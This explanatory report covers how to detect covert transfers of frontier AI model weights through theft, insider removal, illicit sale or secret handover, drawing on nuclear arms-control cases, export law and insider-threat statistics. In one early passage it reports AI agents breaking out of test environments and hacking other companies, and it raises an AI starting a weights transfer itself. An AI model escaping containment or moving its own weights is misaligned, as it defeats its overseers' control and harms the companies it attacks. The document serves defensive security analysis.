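# Detecting covert transfers of frontier AI model weights before or during delivery

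## What a covert transfer of model weights is

An AI model's weights are the numbers adjusted during its training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has hundreds of billions of them or more. When a user types a question, software converts the text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate an answer one token (about four characters of English text) at a time. The developers of the most advanced models, known as frontier models, mostly keep the weights private and sell access to the answers.

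In a covert transfer, a working copy of the weights passes secretly to someone else, such as a rival company, a criminal group or a foreign state. The transfer has to be detected while the people behind it are still planning it, preparing it or moving the file. Little can be done after delivery, because nobody can recall a copy.

### Why a copy is enough

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, studied how developers could protect their weights. It focused on weights because training a frontier model takes huge amounts of computing power, data and know-how. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the finished weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent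 per thousand tokens. The architecture is a poor barrier because an engineer can memorise it, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights file.

These figures are from 2024, and training costs have probably risen since then, widening the gap. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the cost of today's training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars and cites a projection of more than $1 billion by 2027.

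A copy also frees its holder from the developer's supervision. The developer can monitor how customers use its model, refuse some requests and close accounts, but it cannot do any of this when the model runs on somebody else's machines.

The running example is a weights file of 1 terabyte (TB), or a trillion bytes, which is the size of a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each. The same model takes up 2 TB at two bytes per weight, and half a terabyte at half a byte per weight, though it then loses some accuracy. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2025, is about the size of the example, with about a trillion weights at roughly one byte each. Developers of closed models rarely disclose their sizes. RAND says only that frontier models were "reaching terabytes" and would grow, so a given model could be several times larger than the example.

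RAND counts this bulk as an advantage for the defender, since a large file is easier to monitor than a small one. That holds only where someone measures how much data leaves. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from Claude developer Anthropic, describes criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group taking more than a terabyte from a technology provider. They were after identity numbers and payment cards, but they took as much data as the example file contains.

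### Where the copies sit

A developer always has more than one copy of a model's weights. The training cluster holds the weights during training and saves snapshots to storage, where the finished file also goes. Each group of inference servers, the computers that answer users' requests, then loads its own copy, and a popular model needs many such groups.

Some of those servers belong to other companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer frontier models to their own cloud customers. CNAS points out that a request for Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service goes to Amazon and not to Anthropic, which may see little or nothing of it. CNAS is writing about users' requests, but developers plausibly have the same limited view of activity on the servers themselves, so it would fall to the cloud company's staff to notice an unusual copying job.

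Developers cannot keep the weights offline, because customers expect answers at any hour, but they can limit who reads the file. RAND observes that most work with a model does not require open access to the full weights, and recommends interfaces that let people use the model without being able to copy it. When fewer people and programs have a legitimate reason to read the whole file, a full read stands out more.

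### The definition, and four forms

In a covert transfer, someone passes on a usable copy of the model weights and hides the transfer from whoever is entitled to forbid it or be told about it.

An encrypted file does not count as a usable copy until the recipient also has the key, and a fragment does not count as one until enough of the rest arrives to run the model. The entitlement to forbid a transfer or be told of it can come from ownership, a contract, a law or a treaty. Two parties can therefore keep a lawful transfer secret from the public without making it covert in this sense. A company can also make a covert transfer of its own weights, if the law requires it to ask a government first and it does not.

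| Form | Who passes the copy | Who does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Outside theft | Intruders who break into machines that hold the weights | The developer, or the partner running the machines |
| Removal by an insider | An employee, contractor or partner's technician with authorised access | The developer |
| Illicit sale | Anyone who has a copy and no right to sell it | The developer, and usually the authorities |
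| Secret handover | The developer's own leadership, or its government | A regulator, an ally or a treaty partner |

The first three overlap: an intruder may recruit an insider, and someone selling weights has usually stolen them. Secret handover poses a different detection problem because the people who would normally raise the alarm are the ones making the transfer. An AI system could also start a transfer itself. That possibility became harder to dismiss in July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments and hacked into other companies, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026).

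### Distillation, remote access and publication

Much of what the press and politicians call model theft is distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. The recipient never obtains the weights. It gets a large body of text, and training on that text makes its own model behave more like the original. Plenty of distillation is legitimate. For example, developers distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

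Reported cases of distillation, the disputed kind of covert transfer, have become very large. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it had accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a bigger campaign, which CyberScoop, quoting Anthropic's later report, describes as the largest the company has measured. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the total as more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. All these counts and attributions come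 from Anthropic, which considers itself the victim.

CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI that the 16 million exchanges in the February case amounted to 150 to 400 billion tokens. At four characters per token, that is 0.6 to 1.6 TB of text. The three companies may therefore have received about as many bytes as the example weights file contains, but they still could not run Claude. A distillation campaign and a transfer of weights cannot be distinguished by counting bytes alone.

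The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. CNAS shares this concern but concedes that outsiders can't directly measure how much distillation contributed to this progress. Measuring it would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, and outsiders have neither the model nor the data.

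The confusion of terms extends to proposed legislation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026 addresses the unauthorised acquisition of capabilities through "model extraction attacks", which covers distillation. In this debate, "theft" can therefore mean either copying a model's weights or training another model on its outputs.

Remote access is when a party that the developer has barred, for example because of the country it is in, uses the model through false accounts or a reseller. The party gets answers only while the access lasts, and the developer can end it by closing the accounts. The same traffic can be both remote access and distillation. For example, Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed live conversations with their own customers through Claude and kept the responses as training data.

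Open publication gives the weights to everyone, but it is not covert when the owner does it openly and lawfully. RAND notes that there is then no further point in guarding particular copies. A leak that ends in publication can begin with a covert transfer, as when an insider secretly passes the weights to someone who then posts them online. The posting reveals the earlier transfer.

### An authorised case: o3 at Los Alamos

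In *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, a Vox article, Keating (2026) reports that an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security at Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, in May 2025. They brought locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. Keating toured the laboratory in January 2026, so he did not see the delivery, and he does not say who described it to him. The installation is better supported, because Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced in August 2025 that o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, as a resource shared with the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories.

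This was not a covert transfer, even though it looks like one from the outside, with some of a company's most valuable data leaving its control on physical media, under guard, for a computer with no connection to the internet. The owner consented, and the government concerned was the customer. The agreement was also public. OpenAI had announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put o1 or another model of that series on Venado, and the Los Alamos National Laboratory had announced the same agreement in January 2025, months before the briefcases arrived.

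The transfer would have been covert if an OpenAI employee had taken the same briefcases to the same laboratory without the company's approval. That would be removal by an insider, even with a friendly recipient. It would also have been covert if the delivery had gone ahead as agreed, but a technician at Los Alamos had then made an extra copy for an organisation outside the agreement without OpenAI's knowledge. In a third version, OpenAI's leadership flies the cases to a foreign laboratory without telling anyone, even though the law requires a licence.

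These versions of a transfer would look the same to a witness. They differ in who had agreed to what, so a detector needs a reliable record of approved movements to compare against. Without one, a guard who sees a case of drives leaving can't tell whether the move was approved.

### Planning, setup and delivery

The Los Alamos case also shows the three stages of a transfer. The parties first reached an agreement, and then they had to prepare the files and the supercomputer. After that, someone made the trip. The parties to a covert transfer go through the same stages but have more to hide.

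During planning, the people behind a transfer decide to attempt it and recruit others. A foreign intelligence service might choose a target, or a disgruntled engineer might start looking for a buyer. Nobody has touched the weights yet, so detection at this stage means that someone in a position to object learns of the intention, perhaps from an intercepted message or from a colleague who reports being approached. The evidence is about people and may stay ambiguous for a long time.

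Setup means gaining access and preparing the source and destination for the transfer. At the source, it includes obtaining passwords or permissions and staging the file, which means gathering, compressing or splitting it inside the network before it leaves. At the destination, it includes finding computers that can run the model. Detecting setup means noticing some of this activity and connecting it with a possible transfer. If a monitoring system flags a strange login but an analyst closes the case as routine, the developer has collected an indicator without detecting setup.

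Delivery is moving the file to the recipient, over a network or by hand. It ends when the recipient holds a usable copy, and an alarm counts as detection only if it comes before then. In the 1 TB example, an alarm after 600 GB have been sent comes while the transfer can still be stopped. An alarm the next morning, after the transfer has finished, may help investigators find the culprit but can't prevent the delivery. Over a fast enough connection, delivery can take only minutes.

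In real cases, some stages can be brief, overlap or be unnecessary. An administrator who can already read the full weights needs little setup at the source. A group might send small pieces for weeks while still arranging computers at the other end, so that setup and delivery overlap. In a secret handover by the owner, the owner already has access. The activity a defender can hope to detect depends heavily on which of these cases they face.

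### How well developers guard the weights

The usual yardstick for a developer's defences is a scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that RAND set out in its 2024 study. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the defences should probably be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts, without a large effort against this particular target.
- SL3: organised cybercrime groups, and insiders.
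- SL4: the standard operations of leading state cyber services.
- SL5: the operations that the most capable of those services treat as a top priority.

RAND built the scale from published cases and interviews with 32 people, including 14 staff at frontier AI companies and 6 people from government security work. Only two were specialists in insider threats, which is few given how many ways of reaching the weights involve staff. RAND's ratings of which attackers can carry out which attack methods are rounded averages of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The levels are best read as informed judgement in a field with few public incidents.

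RAND's security levels also don't directly measure how soon a developer's staff would notice an attempted theft, though a developer at SL4 should be hard to steal from. And because RAND considered only what AI companies can do for their own security, the levels don't cover cases where a company's leadership gives the weights away.

### The public record

RAND counted only one case, "and arguably two", in which someone irreversibly leaked one of the most capable models of its time. The clear case is Meta's LLaMA, which appeared online in March 2023 after Meta had shared it with approved researchers. The arguable one is a model from the French developer Mistral, whose chief executive confirmed a leak in January 2024 and blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the copy came from someone outside the company who had received it legitimately, rather than from a break-in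 at the developer.

Both also became public because someone posted the file. A state that obtained a competitor's weights would have strong reasons to stay quiet, so this short list is weak evidence that covert transfers are rare. It may include only transfers whose recipients did not care about being noticed.

In April 2026, senators sent nine questions to each of nine companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, with answers due by 20 May (Axios, *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards*, 2026). They asked how the companies vet and monitor staff in privileged roles, and how many Chinese nationals had direct or indirect access to weights. They also asked whether each company had a policy of notifying the government when it detected a threat (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

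At the end of September 2026, Ro Khanna wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, asking for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to their companies' weights, and for an account of their defences. Khanna represents Silicon Valley and is the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China. He warned that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a single click, and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. According to Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, few cases of stolen weights are known, whereas there are many reports of distillation. Neither the companies nor the Chinese embassy in Washington immediately responded to Reuters' requests for comment.

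## How copying a file differs from shipping a weapon

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known, so detecting them requires borrowing methods from older fields. The obvious one is arms control, where governments have spent decades trying to detect shipments of missiles, centrifuges and nuclear material. Their methods depend on physical facts about the cargo, several of which aren't true of a file.

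### What gives a physical transfer away

If someone steals a missile, the next stocktake will show one missing, even if nobody saw the theft. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the developer's file in place and working as before.

Weapons are also harder to hide than files because they are bulky. START I, a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, let each side station inspectors around the clock at some of the other's facilities. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), these inspectors checked every vehicle and container large enough to hold an item the treaty limited. They could ignore anything smaller. A guard looking for 1 TB of weights would have to check almost everything, because a memory card of that capacity weighs less than a gram. The file's size matters mainly when it is sent over a network.

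Nuclear programmes can also be visible from a distance. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, note that enriching uranium and reprocessing plutonium produce detectable emissions or need large, observable plants. Weights emit nothing, and although the data centre that runs them gives off heat and draws a lot of power, so does a data centre running anything else. Satellite images can therefore show where the building is, but not which model is inside.

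Heavy goods take days or weeks to move, which gives analysts time to compare reports and officials time to get permission for a search. Copying 1 TB over a fast connection can take minutes, unless an upload limit slows it down. A cargo ship also has to stop at ports, where customs officers can check the cargo against its paperwork. Weights sent over a network don't go through customs. An officer might come across a drive in a traveller's luggage, but would have to read it to learn what was on it, and can't if the traveller has encrypted it.

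Seizing a drive full of weights does less to stop a transfer than seizing a crate of centrifuges. The centrifuge seller has to make more, while the sender of the weights can make another copy for the price of another drive. Police still stop that delivery and may learn who was involved, but to end the attempt, investigators have to find everyone who holds a copy.

Physical detection was never reliable either. According to Allison and Herzog, undeclared sites and foreign purchases caused nuclear inspectors to largely miss Iraq's secret weapons programme, which came to light in 1991. They still think detectors have had the advantage. In their model, detectors start with a capability of 50 and states trying to evade them start with 20. They chose these scores to reflect what they see as the current consensus rather than measuring them. They warn that AI could help evaders catch up.

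### An account that always balances

Nuclear plants can't count on a guard seeing every theft, so they keep accounts. At regular intervals, staff measure all the material in an area and calculate how much is unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg. It should have 125 kg left, but staff measure only 122 kg:

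120 + 40 − 35 − 122 = 3 kg

The missing 3 kg may be stuck in pipework, or the scales may be inaccurate. But if the plant's measurements are normally accurate to within about 1 kg, somebody should investigate. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough that someone could make a bomb. A thief taking 3 kg a year would need almost three years to collect that much, and the accounts would show a shortfall each year.

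The method gets weaker as plants get bigger. A plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could be off by 80 kg, ten times the IAEA's figure, so inspectors also use seals and cameras.

Now take a developer that starts the month with 12 authorised copies of its weights, adds 3 for new inference servers and deletes 1. It should have 14. An insider has copied the file to a drive and taken it home, but the count at the end of the month still finds 14 copies:

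12 + 3 − 1 − 14 = 0

Removing *d* kilograms of plutonium lowers the closing stock by *d*, so the sum comes to *d*. Copying a file doesn't change the closing stock, so the sum comes to zero however many copies the insider takes. More accurate counting wouldn't help, because the developer does have the 14 copies it thinks it has.

Counting copies still has some use. An insider who is staging the weights may leave an extra copy on a company machine for a while. A count made during that time would find 15 copies, and the formula would give −1, a surplus. Once the insider deletes the extra copy, the account balances again.

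A better approach is to record what people do with the file. If the records show 15 full reads of the weights but only 14 approvals, deleting the copy doesn't remove the discrepancy. This method works only if the records are complete and the insider can't edit them.

### Cuba, 1962: found during setup

In the summer of 1962, the Soviet Union began secretly shipping Cuba nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. American intelligence missed the planning. In a joint estimate on 19 September, the intelligence agencies judged that putting such missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with past Soviet practice. The first of them had already arrived. John McCone, the director of the CIA, disagreed with the estimate. A U-2 spy plane had photographed new anti-aircraft missiles on the island on 29 August, and he suspected that they were there to protect something more important.

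American intelligence also missed the start of the delivery of the missiles to Cuba. The missiles were over 20 metres long, but they crossed the Atlantic below the decks of merchant ships, and crews unloaded them at night. People in Cuba noticed convoys with very long trailers, but their reports reached the CIA among a mass of others, most of them wrong. The CIA's inspector general reviewed the episode that November and counted about 3,500 reports from agents and refugees. In hindsight, he considered only eight to be valid indications of the missiles.

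Photographs could have settled the matter sooner, but in September officials in Washington restricted flights over Cuba because they feared losing a U-2. As a result, no U-2 photographed the interior of western Cuba for more than five weeks. Barrett and Holland trace these decisions in *Blind over Cuba* (2012).

A U-2 finally crossed western Cuba on 14 October and photographed launch sites under construction near San Cristóbal. Analysts recognised the missiles partly from technical manuals supplied by Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer who spied for Britain and the United States. President Kennedy learned of the discovery on 16 October and had almost a week to choose a response before announcing a naval blockade.

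The analysts' picture was still incomplete. They put the number of Soviet troops at around 10,000 when there were about 42,000. They also never confirmed that nuclear warheads were on the island, although a ship had delivered the first ones on 4 October. Americans learned only in 1992, from a former Soviet general, that some of the warheads were for short-range battlefield weapons.

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy had time to act because the missiles weren't ready to fire when they came off the ships. Soviet crews needed weeks to prepare the sites, and the work was visible from the air. A recipient of model weights can set up the computers beforehand in an existing building and run the model soon after the file arrives. Investigators who miss the delivery are therefore unlikely to have weeks to respond before the model is in use.

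The removal of physical weapons is also easier to verify. At the end of the crisis, the Soviet Union agreed to take the missiles home, and its crews uncovered them on the decks of the departing ships so that the Americans could count them. The Americans counted 42, the number Moscow had declared, and each missile on a departing ship was one fewer in Cuba. Watching a recipient delete a weights file would give no such assurance, because the recipient could have another copy.

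### The *BBC China*, 2003: stopped during delivery

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, ran a network that sold nuclear technology to several countries. One customer, Libya, wanted thousands of centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium for reactors or bombs.

President George W. Bush gave the American account of one interception in a February 2004 speech at the National Defense University. British and American intelligence identified a shipment of centrifuge parts from a factory in Malaysia and followed it to Dubai, where they watched workers transfer it to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. German and Italian authorities stopped the ship after it had passed through the Suez Canal. They found several 40-foot containers of parts, which the manifest listed as used machine parts.

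The sea voyage gave the authorities time to arrange the search, and the containers were too big to hide. But the agencies knew which ship to stop because they had spent years infiltrating Khan's network. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had worked at the Malaysian factory, later told Swiss television that he had tipped off American intelligence about the shipment.

Even with that help, the search missed a container, which travelled on to Libya. Libya had by then renounced its weapons programme, and it reported the container's arrival in early 2004. Because the container was a single object, Libya could still hand it over.

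The kind of intelligence work done on Khan's associates would also be useful in a case involving weights, because an informer who knows that someone has agreed to supply a model is just as useful as one who knows about a shipment of centrifuges. Tracking the cargo would work poorly. Khan's suppliers could put a given set of parts on only one ship, but someone sending weights can send copies by several routes at once, so authorities who intercept one copy can't conclude that the recipient didn't get another.

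### The Khan network's digital designs

The closest precedent for stolen weights also involves Khan's network. Libya bought paper drawings of an old Chinese nuclear warhead from Khan and handed them over after giving up its programme. Investigators later found that members of the network also had weapon designs on their computers, including designs for a smaller and more advanced warhead. The computers belonged to Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich, whom the Swiss authorities were investigating.

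In a September 2008 report on Libya, the IAEA noted that much of the network's sensitive information, including information on weapon design, was in electronic form, which made it easier to use and spread. Although investigators had the files, the machines and the suspects, they couldn't establish how many copies existed or who had them. David Albright, an American physicist who studies nuclear smuggling, warned in June 2008 that the network might have sold the designs long before anyone found them. If it had, the files on the Tinners' computers might not have shown it.

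In May 2008, Swiss President Pascal Couchepin announced that the government had destroyed its set of the designs under IAEA supervision, to keep them from terrorists and other states. At the end of that year, officials found more copies in the federal prosecutors' files. The government had lost track of copies in its own offices, even though it had legal control of the evidence and good reason to be thorough.

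The shipments to Cuba and on the *BBC China* were detected early enough to stop at least part of the delivery, but the digital designs were detected so late that nobody could say whether they had been delivered. A developer that finds signs of an old intrusion on a machine holding weights could likewise be unable to tell whether the weights were transferred.

### Where weights are easier to watch

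In some ways, the Khan precedent makes transfers of model weights seem harder to detect than they are. A useful set of drawings can fit on a memory stick or in a few emails. Sending the 1 TB example file as 25-megabyte email attachments would take 40,000 emails. Software that would never detect someone sending a drawing has a reasonable chance of detecting a terabyte transfer, provided the developer has configured it to do so.

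Weights are also stored in fewer places than the files of Khan's associates, who kept them on private computers in homes and workshops. No government had a list of those computers, but a frontier developer should be able to list the clusters that hold its weights, including those at its cloud partners. This advantage disappears once a copy gets out, because the recipient can keep it anywhere.

Nobody can make a bomb from a design alone. Allison and Herzog point out that the final assembly of a nuclear weapon can happen in a small laboratory, so monitors have long concentrated on the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs. Advanced AI chips play a similar role for model weights, since a recipient needs many scarce chips to run a frontier model for millions of users.

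The comparison with fissile material is imperfect because AI chips are easier to obtain. Companies and governments around the world already own them for lawful purposes, and anyone with a credit card can rent some, which is not true of weapons-grade uranium. A few servers can also run one copy of a large model, so the shortage of chips limits how widely a recipient can use stolen weights more than whether it can use them at all.

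Model weights lose some of their value over time, while bomb designs mostly keep theirs. The Chinese warhead design that Khan sold to Libya dated from the 1960s and would still have been dangerous. A stolen frontier model may fall well behind the best models within a year, so a competitor gains less from an old copy. But a criminal who wants help with hacking may not care that a better model exists.

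### How export control handles intangible transfers

Export law had to deal with copying long before model weights became a concern, because a company that needed a licence to ship a machine could otherwise avoid the requirement by emailing the plans.

American export rules cover intangible technology as well as physical goods, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. The rules also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer in California can therefore make an illegal export by showing a controlled file to a foreign colleague at the next desk.

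Under the export rules, sending technology abroad with strong end-to-end encryption generally doesn't count as an export, as long as the sender doesn't deliberately store it in Russia or a country under an American arms embargo. But knowingly giving someone a key that lets them read controlled technology requires the same authorisation as an export. An encrypted weights file isn't usable until the recipient can decrypt it, so an investigator may have to look for the transfer of a key, which is only a few dozen bytes long.

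Customs officers have no shipment to inspect in these cases, so enforcement depends heavily on records and on people reporting breaches. American exporters must generally keep records of their transactions for five years. Officials can ask for these records, and auditors can compare emails, download logs and lists of foreign staff with the licences a company holds. Officials learn of other breaches when an employee or a competitor tips them off, or when a company reports itself.

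Two recent cases in Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) show what such evidence looks like. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip design software, admitted to 61 violations in 2025 and faced combined penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. One of its customers was an alias for China's National University of Defense Technology, which is on the US list of restricted organisations. Cadence already had much of the warning evidence. Its legal team had spotted red flags linking the two names and worked to drop the customer, but exports to an associated organisation followed.

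The other case is Bosch, the German engineering company, which sold sensors and software for use by the Chinese company Huawei or its affiliates without the American licences that a 2020 rule required. Bosch reported itself and received a civil penalty of about $36 million in June 2026. The Justice Department declined to prosecute, citing the voluntary disclosure among its reasons.

Authorities can use these methods to punish a careless exporter years later. The methods are much less effective at stopping a covert transfer of weights in progress, and a company that deliberately makes such a transfer will not report it.

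Tips have a better record against deliberate concealment, including concealed violations of arms treaties. Wasil and colleagues describe how defectors exposed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, which violated a treaty with no formal inspections. In 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret parts of Iran's nuclear programme. IAEA inspectors, who now knew where to look, then visited and found that Iran had broken its obligations.

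### The American rule on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration put model weights on the US export control list for the first time. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs these controls, created an entry called ECCN 4E091. An ECCN, or export control classification number, identifies which rules apply to an item.

In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security shared RAND's view that the weights were the part of a model most worth guarding. It also saw a risk of theft or diversion whenever a powerful model goes abroad, even to a trusted company in an allied country. The framework therefore required a licence for exports to any destination and aimed to ensure that weights stored abroad were kept under strict security.

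The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations (individual calculations). The bureau would apply a presumption of denial to every licence application, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). Open-weight models were exempt, as the law firm King & Spalding explains, but the rule covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with American technology.

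Nobody ever had to comply with the rule, because on 13 May 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. For the next 18 months, the rule was neither enforced nor repealed. In a May 2026 decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, Congress's audit office, the GAO, concluded that the rule was still legally in effect because the department hadn't completed the steps needed to repeal it.

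The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the old rule in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) dates the change to 19 November and lists ECCN 4E091 among the provisions removed. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the extension to weights produced abroad was also removed. The new rule concentrates on advanced chips and on data centres that rent out computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. It also confirms that the bureau never enforced the old rule, so there is no experience of how well a licensing rule for weights would expose illegal transfers.

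In June 2026, the government controlled two models by another route, an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a company immediately and without public consultation. Anthropic received one on 12 June covering its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes this as unprecedented and notes that the requirement applied to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, and the models went offline until the government withdrew the controls on 30 June, as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) recounts.

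An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether the letter had a sound legal basis. It points out that the bureau has previously taken the view that potential access to technology doesn't amount to releasing it. On that view, proving that a foreign engineer had permission to open a weights file wouldn't prove an export. Investigators would need evidence that the engineer had actually seen or obtained something, which again depends on logs of who read the file.

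Since 19 November 2026, the American control list has had no entry specifically for model weights. Stealing them can still be a crime under trade-secret and computer-hacking laws, restrictions on particular foreign organisations can still apply, and the government could send another letter at short notice. But a developer that sends its own weights abroad no longer faces a general licence requirement specific to weights. An intelligence analyst who learns of such a transfer has no weights licences to check it against, and would have to find out from the developer, or from someone inside it, whether the transfer was supposed to happen.

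## How strong a warning is and how early it must come

Suppose a developer's log shows that an engineer read the whole weights file at two in the morning. The log entry is an indicator, meaning an observable fact that is more likely if a transfer is under way than if it isn't. It isn't proof, because the engineer could have been repairing a server. Finding the file on a recipient's machine would be close to proof, but by then the transfer would have succeeded.

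Anyone who wants to stop a transfer has to act on indicators, so they need to know how much an indicator should change their minds and how long they have left to respond.

### What one alarm is worth

An indicator's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the indicator is to appear if a transfer is under way than if it isn't. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of innocent cases it flags.

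Take a company where 3,000 people have access to systems that hold the weights, and one of them is preparing a transfer. A detector catches 90% of real cases and flags 1% of honest people, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 90. That sounds strong. But 1% of the 2,999 honest people is about 30, and the detector can flag at most one guilty person:

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 30) = about 3%

A flagged person is therefore innocent about 97% of the time. People who expect the chance of guilt to be nearer 90% are overlooking how rare guilt is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. The example also makes the detector look better by assuming that somebody is guilty. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that anyone at the company is preparing a transfer, the chance that a flagged person is guilty drops from about 3% to about 0.3%.

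False alarms are a worse problem for software that checks individual actions. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only about 1 in 100,000 innocent records. If it flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of industrial control rooms suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

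Since 2018, Google has used a detector with a much lower false-alarm rate. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it looks for malicious insiders by comparing what people open with what they and their colleagues normally work on. When the team mixed simulated attacks into real activity, the system could identify attackers while flagging fewer than 0.01% of users a day. For a workforce of 100,000, that is up to ten false alarms a day, the number the team budgeted to investigate. A company of 3,000 would get about one every three days.

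The drawback is that more attackers go unnoticed, which Kantchelian and colleagues accept as necessary. The same trade-off appears in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which gives an example of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. A lie-detector test sensitive enough to catch 8 of the spies would also fail 1,598 loyal employees. With a stricter threshold, the test would fail only 39 loyal employees but catch only 2 spies. Both results assume a test more accurate than the council thought polygraphs could be.

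### Combining indicators

A second indicator can make a weak case much stronger. The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

In the company of 3,000, the odds that a given person is preparing a transfer start at 1 to 2,999. The first alarm multiplies those odds by 90, which gives about 0.03 to 1, or a probability of 3%. Suppose the same person then shows a second sign, such as repeated logins at night, that appears in half of real cases and in 1% of honest people. This sign has a likelihood ratio of 50, so it raises the odds to 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%.

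That only works if honest people who trigger the first sign are no more likely than other honest people to show the second. In practice, the two signs often share an innocent cause. For example, an engineer doing an emergency repair may read the whole weights file and also log in at night. The value of the second sign therefore depends on how common it is among the 30 or so honest people the detector has already flagged. The table assumes that the second sign still appears in half of real cases.

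| Flagged honest people who also show the second sign | Likelihood ratio of the second sign | Probability that a person with both signs is preparing a transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 50 | 60% |
| 5% | 10 | 23% |
| 10% | 5 | 13% |
| 50% | 1 | 3% |

In the last row, the second sign adds no evidence. An analyst who multiplied by 50 anyway would think that an almost certainly innocent person was probably guilty.

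Google's system deals with some shared causes by discarding an alarm when several people with similar colleagues open similar things at about the same time, because they probably have a common business reason. The filter relies on the assumption that compromising several people is much harder than compromising one, so it might also discard alarms about insiders who are working together.

Another approach is to ignore anyone who shows only one sign. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models as investigators on 51 days of simulated company records. He found that a two-sign rule would always miss a careless employee who left traces in only one kind of record. Models with equally accurate final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in how many false alarms they raised at the first screening. The simulation had only three problem employees, so real companies may see different results.

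The likelihood ratios are hard to estimate. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) proposes a running score for each user that adds up weighted signals, so that a company can step in before the data is gone. Each signal's weight would be set using past records, including known breaches. A developer has enough records of honest staff to estimate false-alarm rates, but hardly any of people stealing model weights. It can pay testers to stage thefts, but real thieves may behave differently.

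### Lists of indicators

Intelligence services faced the same shortage of past cases when they tried to predict surprise attacks. From about 1948, American agencies drew up lists of steps the Soviet Union might take before starting a war, a method known as indications and warning. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) explains how it worked. Grabo was an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980 and wrote the original, classified version in the early 1970s.

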